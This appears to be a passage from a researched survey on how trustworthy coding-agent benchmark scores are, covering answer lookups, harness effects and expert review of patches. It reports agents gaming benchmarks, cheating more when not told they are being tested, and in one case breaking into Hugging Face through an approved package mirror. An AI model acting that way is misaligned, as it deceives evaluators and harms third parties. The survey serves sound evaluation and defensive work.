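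Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified's public results. They reasoned that agents relying on memory should solve older tasks more often. Across the 500 tasks, the correlation between the year of the developers' pull request and the solve rate among the ten highest-scoring submissions was −0.069 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to +0.012). Agents solved newer tasks slightly less often, as expected, but the interval includes zero.

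This result makes a strong age effect unlikely. Even with a correlation of −0.148, the year would account for only about 2% of the variation in solve rates (0.148² ≈ 0.022).

The correlation Liu and colleagues report between a fix's age and its solve rate doesn't rule out contamination. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, so all of these fixes were public by then. If later models had seen old and new fixes equally often, remembering them would not make solve rates vary with age. Differences in difficulty between years could also hide an effect. And because Liu and colleagues combined the ten submissions, the correlation cannot show whether one model remembers more than another, which is what matters for a ranking.

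A better test would compare tasks of similar difficulty from before and after a model's training cutoff. The age result and OpenAI's probe are compatible, since a model can have memorized particular fixes without having memorized older fixes better than newer ones.

### Cursor's before-and-after scores

The evidence on lookups is more direct. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that the coding tool company Cursor built to review 731 SWE-Bench Pro trials by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The reviewing agent saw the request and the full record of each trial, but not the verdict, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer.

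Of the successful trials, 63% were judged to have retrieved the fix. In 57% of all trials, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project history supplied with the task.

Cursor then blocked access to the history and most of the web and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

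Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, of which about 400 (63%) would have used a retrieved fix. Closing the two routes removed only about 103 passes overall, so the model could probably solve around three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer. The passes that used a retrieved fix are poor evidence of ability, but lookups inflated the score by only an estimated 14.1 points.

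Datacurve's earlier review also found models looking up answers. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each read the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro trials Datacurve reviewed, while most other models had not. Yet Opus 4.6's score barely fell in Cursor's rerun, so either it could solve most of those tasks unaided or it looked up fewer answers in Cursor's setup. The prompt also affects this behaviour, as Cursor saw more attempts to look up answers when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

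Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, because an agent without web access cannot read ordinary documentation. Opus 4.6's stable score suggests this effect is small, at least for a model that relies less on the web. Cursor has an interest in the conclusion because it has a benchmark based on private code. But it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes a self-serving result less likely.

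### Closing off the history and the network

Cursor's strict harness removes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it for grading. It also blocks network access except to approved package registries, so that the agent can still install software. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that treats history similarly but blocks only GitHub's addresses. That is a weaker control because copies of the answers exist elsewhere. In Cursor's trials, one agent found a copy of SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the gold patch, on another site.

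The Center also warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that the official task environments may still contain the leaks. Developers may therefore have run SWE-Bench Pro under different conditions, so comparing their published scores requires checking which controls each one used.

Agents can also get around a list of approved sites by misusing a service on it. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the network controls through an approved package mirror and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

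The model developer Poolside ran into a similar limit. Its first warning, described in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, was a sudden rise in its model's SWE-Bench Pro score that did not appear on other benchmarks. Poolside fixed the simplest problem by removing the leftover history, but it then reviewed trials and found other problems, some of which it could not solve by repairing the benchmark. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used let agents look up answers through the history or the web. Poolside removed the leaked history from the affected benchmarks, reviewed its models' trials and found no significant cheating.

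Instructions alone are a weaker control. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With these instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

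### Reading the record of a trial

When an evaluator allows web access, the main way to find out whether the agent looked up the answer is to read its transcript, which records its actions and sometimes its reasoning. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists four behaviours to look for: retrieving the solution, searching for outside information about it, recovering it from project history, and reasoning about the hidden tests or the grader. The fourth is weaker evidence, since an agent can reason about the tests and still write an honest solution.

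Language models usually read the transcripts first because there are too many for people to read. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adjusted its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. It still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every successful case it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed some.

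Different reviews can find very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In his own audit, he found it in 37.1% of passes under the basic instructions. Without those passes, the average pass rate would fall from 41.5% to 26.1%. NIST's rate is a share of logs, while his is a share of passes, and the two may cover different models, so missed cases are only one possible reason for the gap.

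*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent takes one. This compares how readily models cheat more reliably, but it doesn't show how much cheating inflated their scores on the original tasks, which had no planted shortcuts.

### Private tasks and separate graders

Private tasks keep an agent from remembering or looking up the answer, as long as neither the task nor its solution has leaked. OpenAI recommends them for this reason but calls the approach resource-intensive. For public benchmarks, it suggests password-protecting the files and marking them with canary strings, which are distinctive text that helps developers keep the files out of training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter out everything that contains them, and they don't cover the original pull request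 or the project's release notes.

Even on a private task, an agent may be able to access the grader's expected answers or interfere with the verdict. The risk is greatest when the tests run in an environment that the agent has changed. Grading in a separate environment helps, but the grader still has to run the agent's code there.

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, apply privilege separation, a principle from computer security that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Their framework, SplitBench, grades a submission in three steps:

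1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench collects the files that it changed within a permitted area.
2. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the task in a second environment, which has no network access. It runs the submission on the test inputs there and records the outputs.
3. A separate program called the Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the verdict. The answers never enter either of the other environments.

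In the DeepSWE task `abs-stepped-slices`, for example, the second environment receives the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` and returns whatever the agent's code produces. Only the Oracle has the correct result, "ace". A false report that the tests passed therefore has no effect, except on regression tests in the converted benchmarks.

AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE version 1.1, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then had agents attack the converted tasks with full knowledge of the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attack attempts. Most of the others passed because the original tests were weak, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

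The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks that the converting agents had written, which shows that these graders are often open to attacks designed for the task. SplitBench was guaranteed to accept none, because a converted task entered the study only if it rejected all the attacks written for it.

SplitBench cannot stop a model from remembering a published solution or finding it on an approved site, so controls on history and web access are still needed alongside it.

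### Unequal cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

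These rates cannot be used to correct coding scores, because Gray Swan tests ordinary tasks and counts any shortcut that defeats the purpose of the work. For example, one agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using. A model may take shortcuts like this without looking up answers on SWE-Bench Pro, or the reverse.

A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a task designed to tempt them to cheat was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

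Lookups that raise every score equally don't change a ranking, so unequal cheating rates matter more to it than a high average rate. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the models ranked differently under Cursor's two harnesses. The ranks below are out of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor listed.

| Model and setting | Standard harness | Rank | Strict harness | Rank |
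|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 1 | 82.03% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 3 | 80.47% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 9 | 71.60% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 10 | 75.20% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 15 | 76.06% | 8 |

Composer 2.5 was almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but more than four points behind it in the strict one, where agents could not easily look up the fixes. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.7 in both, but most of its apparent improvement disappeared in the strict harness, where its lead fell from 6.4 points to 1.6.

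## Controlling for the harness and the test environment

Blocking access to the answers changes only what an agent can look up. The harness also determines which tools the model has, how much of the conversation it still sees, what happens when a command hangs, and when the trial ends. Any of these can turn a pass into a fail, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

### One model across many harnesses

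Public results for SWE-bench Verified suggest how much a model's score can vary with the harness. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu and colleagues measured the range of scores for every model that appears with at least two harnesses. The median range was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears with nine harnesses, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. By comparison, the thirty highest-scoring entries all lie within 8.8 points of each other.

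When a harness helps some models more than others, no fixed correction for the harness can recover a ranking of the models. Liu and colleagues tested for this in nine comparisons, each between two harnesses and two models. For example, the harness epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. The difference, 44 tasks, is called an interaction. Six of the nine interactions stayed statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In two of the six, the better harness changed with the model. Agentless and epam-ai-run, for instance, swapped places between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

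These data are observational. Teams chose which combinations to submit, worked at different times and did different amounts of tuning. Three entries that name the same harness and model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so some of the variation comes from new versions of a harness or from chance. The comparison with the top thirty also makes the harness effect look larger than it is, because those entries were selected for their high scores, while a model's range includes its score with its weakest harness.

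### Swapping the harness in an experiment

A controlled comparison holds the model and tasks fixed and changes only the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this with seven models and three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. They also reran many combinations unchanged. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the verdict on 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and no harness led consistently. Changing the model changed 26%.

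Without reruns, researchers can easily mistake chance for a harness effect. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) compares five harnesses on 413 tasks. With a Qwen model, two of them solved almost the same number of tasks, yet each solved dozens that the other missed. But when Liu and Han reran a Qwen model on 445 tasks, 13% of the verdicts changed. At that rate, about 54 of 413 verdicts would change, so dozens of differences may be only weak evidence of a harness effect.

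Some pairings of model and harness do show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Of the 34 OpenCode trials that ended with a cut-off response, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, though the gap between the two was under two points on the larger set.

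Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a larger interaction on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Tasks solved out of 63 | OpenHands harness | PI harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

Claude led GPT-6 Astra by five tasks in OpenHands but trailed it by 19 in PI, a shift of 24 tasks, or 38 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the five-task lead could be chance, but the 24-task shift probably isn't. PI's lack of a default time limit on commands may partly explain the shift. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on most commands, whereas a model that doesn't can get stuck waiting for one that never finishes.

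A harness can also score badly because of how the evaluator connected it to the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in the same harness with two different adapters. An adapter is the code that passes the task to the harness and collects the patch. The score was 19.3% with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full one. With the bare adapter, the grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches to the repository. Evaluators should check the share of patches that cannot be applied before comparing harnesses, because a patch in the wrong format is not evidence of how well an agent programs.

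### Which harness to use

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal harness for every model | Which model does best with the same simple tools? | The tools may suit some models better than others |
| Each vendor's own harness | Which product does best as sold? | The score doesn't separate the model from the harness |
| Every model in every harness | Does the order of the models depend on the harness? | The number of runs grows quickly |

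The benchmarking company Vals AI uses a minimal harness because it "puts the evaluation burden squarely on the model rather than the harness." In a post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, and warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. A small public harness is also easy for others to rerun.

But a simple harness may still favor some models over others. The Center for AI Safety evaluated models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, which provides only a command line, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own harness.

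| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 in the developers' figures. The two smaller GPT models scored 12 to 15 points lower in the minimal harness than in Codex. Training may explain some of this. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that developers may have trained a model with particular conventions for using tools, which a harness can match well or badly.

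A vendor's own harness is the right choice for someone deciding which product to buy, but it is less reliable for finding the best a model can do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on a Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where the vendor's harness, Claude Code, comes last at 58.0%, compared with 79.8% for ForgeCode. Both comparisons are observational, and outside teams may have tuned their harnesses to the benchmark.

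In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendors because it sets one noisy score against the best of four others, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided this problem by comparing each vendor's harness with a single alternative, deepagents, which works with models from many vendors. He ran each of 80 private tasks twice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval for Opus runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points. Opus scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents on repository tasks, but 23.7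 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the split needs a new test, but it shows how the mix of tasks could decide which harness looks better.

Running every model in every harness is the only one of these designs that directly measures interactions between models and harnesses. Li and colleagues needed 60 configurations to cross four harnesses with five models on three benchmarks. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed four harnesses with four models and found that the ranking of the harnesses varied with both the model and the benchmark. Evaluators often can't run every combination with commercial harnesses that support only one vendor's models. A model's average score over several harnesses still depends on which harnesses the evaluator picked.

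Epoch AI combines two of the designs on SWE-bench Verified. Its standard harness offers every model editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's style, because these come from the two leading programming interfaces and other developers often adopt them. It also reports some results from Claude Code and Codex. For ranking models, the best compromise is probably to run them all in a common harness and check the ranking with a second one. If the rankings differ, the evaluator should publish both.

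### Datacurve's ten-task check

Every model on DeepSWE's leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent, so the ranking could be skewed if this harness holds some models back. To test this, Datacurve compared mini-SWE-agent with the vendor's own command-line harness for three model families, using ten tasks and one run per combination. Kim criticises the experiment in *Auditing DeepSWE*, saying that Datacurve reported no confidence intervals or significance tests but claimed that mini-SWE-agent "matches or beats every native harness at comparable token cost."

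Both harnesses attempted the same tasks, so the appropriate analysis is a paired one, such as McNemar's exact test. This test uses only the tasks on which the two harnesses got different verdicts. If neither harness is better, each such disagreement is equally likely to favour either of them, like a coin toss. When all *m* disagreements favour the same harness, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)^m

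Five disagreements in the same direction give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031. At least six of the ten tasks would therefore have to differ in the same direction for p to fall below 0.05, a gap of 60 percentage points. If mini-SWE-agent lowered a model's score by 10 or 20 points, this experiment would almost never detect it.

Even if the harnesses had received the same verdict on all ten tasks, their verdicts could still plausibly differ on up to 26% of tasks in general (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). Pooling the three model families gives 30 pairs, but these come from the same ten tasks, and a loss for one vendor could cancel a gain for another.

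Other evidence supports Datacurve's choice for some models. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 in each of three Claude Code runs. On 391 other tasks, it scored 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code, a difference that was not significant after correction. But GPT-5's much lower leaderboard score in mini-SWE-agent suggests that a harness can be fair to Anthropic's models without being fair to OpenAI's. Testing the assumption for DeepSWE requires many more than ten tasks and a separate result for each vendor.

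### Limits, settings and machines

Even evaluators who use the same harness can give models different conditions. Turn limits are one example, because harnesses count turns differently and some have no turn limit. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) capped two harnesses at 40 turns but had no equivalent setting for OpenCode, so it ran until it finished or reached the 15-minute time limit. Between 12% and 29% of its trials exceeded 40 turns.

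The rule for grading trials that run out of time can change which harness scores higher. Arjmandi stopped each trial after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents hit this limit in 32 of 160 trials, and 11 of those patches passed. Anthropic's harness hit it once. Under this rule, deepagents scored 50.0% and Anthropic's harness 48.8%. If every timeout had counted as a failure, deepagents would have scored 43.1%. The DeepSWE leaderboard uses this stricter rule, according to Epoch AI, and also counts a trial as failed when the conversation exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

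Harness design matters more when that text is limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to 20,480 tokens (pieces of words) on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 43 tasks with a harness that kept the full conversation, and 72 with a version that shortened old command output and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. mini-SWE-agent does not condense the conversation, and in one of Liu and Han's runs, 11 of 45 trials with Qwen3.8-27B ended because the conversation had grown too long. Trials with the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too, so the overflow probably prevented fewer than 11 passes. *When Agents Fail* makes such problems visible by reporting how often trials end normally with a result that the grader can use, separately from the success rate.

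Token budgets also favor some harnesses over others. In Vats and Golev's experiment, pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of the gap in token use may come from how each harness counts tokens. Arjmandi corrected his cost figures after finding that his software counted cached input twice for one harness. If 950 of 1,000 input tokens involved the cache, the software recorded 1,950.

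Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, can change the same model's scores. The DeepSWE leaderboard lists each effort level as a separate entry. Li and colleagues requested high effort in every harness, but caution that the same label may not mean the same amount of thinking. In Epoch AI's tests of companies that host open models, one host did not receive the correct effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts cut responses short or returned errors, and Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation for open models.

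Prompts also need to be written carefully. Epoch AI tells models on SWE-bench Verified not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match. This could be good engineering, but the code would fail the hidden tests.

Memory and processor limits also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. In the strictest setting, the system stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment. With no cap, the score was 6 points higher (p < 0.01).

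Tripling the resource limit reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not change the score detectably, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased the score by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others implement the mathematics themselves. A strict limit therefore favours models that use fewer resources and can change how the models rank.

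The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of resources and stopping it only at a higher limit. It advises making the gap between the two large enough to absorb brief peaks but small enough that scores at both levels are about equal. It also advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

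Network access has to be the same for every model, since models differ in how often they look up answers. In early runs that Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials, and Claude models in 4 of 445. But blocking the network can disable parts of a harness. OpenCode downloads its search program at first use, so Liu and Han had to install the program beforehand.

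When several of these conditions change at once, nobody can tell which one changed the score. The upgrade that raised Epoch AI's scores in February 2026 changed the harness, the task environments and the token limits all at once. Epoch AI then reran the key models, so the new results are comparable with each other, but how much of the increase came from the harness is still unknown.

Each evaluation needs repeated runs, even when every setting is fixed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. This variation can mislead, as in Liu and Han's comparison of three harnesses using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks. The harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent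 was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### A minimal control experiment

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require each entry to report the exact versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, and to include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. Such a comparison needs repeated runs to be informative. A small experiment can test whether using the same harness for two models distorts the comparison between them.

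The experiment has two factors, the model and the harness, and four configurations. Each model runs in the common harness and in its vendor's own. Every configuration attempts all the tasks at least twice, which makes eight runs in total, or 904 trials on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The evaluator fixes the conditions described above, grades the gold patches in the same environment, and alternates between configurations so that a slow day at one provider doesn't affect only one of them. The analysis then has four steps:

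1. Count the trials that ended in a timeout, a cut-off response, an infrastructure error or a patch that the grader could not apply. Repair and repeat infrastructure failures, but keep trials that reached a limit of the harness.
2. Count the tasks whose verdict changed between two runs of the same configuration. This gives the level of disagreement to expect from chance.
3. For each model and task, average the verdicts over the runs and subtract the common harness's result from the vendor harness's. The mean over all tasks is the harness effect for that model. To get an interval, resample the tasks many times, keeping all runs of a task together.
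4. Subtract B's harness effect from A's on each task and calculate the mean and interval in the same way. This is the interaction, which measures how much the choice of harness shifts the gap between the models.

A rough formula gives the smallest harness effect that the experiment would detect four times in five at the usual 5% significance level:

δ ≈ 2.8 × √(d / (n × k))

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of runs per configuration, and *d* is the share of tasks on which two single runs disagree. For the interaction, which combines two harness effects, the result is larger by a factor of √2. With *d* at 14%, the rate that Liu and Han used in their own calculation, the formula gives these values:

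| Tasks | Runs per configuration | Harness effect for one model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 1 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 113 | 2 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 113 | 4 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 445 | 1 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 445 | 2 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

The values for repeated runs are a best case because they assume all the disagreement is random. If a harness is consistently better at some tasks and worse at others, more runs of the same tasks will not average out those differences, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

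A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the common harness is fair. To support that claim, the evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies within it, as Liu and Han did with 90% intervals. With 113 tasks and four runs per configuration, the interval for one model's harness effect would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate, so it would fit within a 5-point margin only if the measured effect were below about 2 points.

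## Comparing the grader's verdicts with those of expert developers

A grader and an experienced developer can disagree about a patch even when every model works under the same conditions. The meaning of the disagreement depends on which question the developer answered.

| Question for the expert | What a disagreement with the grader means |
|---|---|
| Does the patch do what the request asks? | One of the two verdicts is wrong, or the request is unclear |
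| Would you merge the patch into the project? | Perhaps a grading error, but the patch may also be correct and badly written |
| Which of two patches is better? | Very little, because both patches may be correct or both wrong |

A patch can behave exactly as requested and still be unfit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which the agent adds a function for printing warnings and uses it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same, but the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the function prints. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch. A grader that checks only the output would pass it, and would be correct about its behaviour.

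A merge doesn't prove that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow programs. Of 30 fixes that developers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers whether they would merge patches written by AI models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Two of the four work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which together supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

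The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 that the grader had passed and 31 that it had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they would with a real contribution, without being told whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

Some conditions favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because the agents' instructions had not covered them. The maintainers also had no automated checks to run. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader, which may have made them less alert to faults.

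As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, mixed in with the others. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only about 68% of them, a rate called the golden baseline.

Across the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. METR then divided the acceptance rates by the golden baseline, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). The two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of submissions and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

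### What the golden baseline corrects

Reviewers sometimes reject good work, and this lowers every author's acceptance rate. Suppose they accept a share *s* of the patches that deserve merging and a share *f* of those that don't. If they accept a share *a* of everything they see, the share that deserves merging is

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches (*s*), the rate at which they accepted the human patches, and no bad ones (*f* = 0). They accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the grader, so the estimated share of passing patches that deserve merging is 0.39 / 0.68, or a little under 60%. Slightly more than 40% therefore do not deserve merging, which METR rounds to "roughly half". If maintainers accepted 5% of bad patches, the gap between them and the grader would be about 26 points instead of 24.

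Uncertainty about the baseline matters more. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and 29 at the high end. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty, so the gap is well established but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse than they should.

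Many of the rejected human patches needed little work. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to a mergeable version. METR therefore repeated the comparison with a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, so minor objections to nearly mergeable patches explain only part of the difference.

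### Why the maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, because they were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. The tests don't measure code quality, so these rejections are not grading errors. Other patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which points to false acceptances. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as describing basic functional failures as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The 24-point gap therefore includes both grading errors and faults the benchmark was not designed to detect, so it isn't an estimate of the false acceptance rate.

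The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many submissions that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'.

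The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the large pytest gap could be due to the project or to a strict reviewer.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch the grader had failed. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and the grader had rejected valid work on only one of those tasks. This supports the assumption, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. OpenAI's audit from the month before had found flaws in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

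The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do, and expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The models were also old by the time the study appeared. The Decoder notes that the study omitted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Today's models are several versions newer than those two.

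There is only weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the grader's pass rate. The estimated difference is 9.6 percentage points per year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

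### The 2025 study of 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller and stricter comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge.

Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not correctly implement the core of the task. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had spent on the average task. These estimates are rough because the reviewers did not maintain either project.

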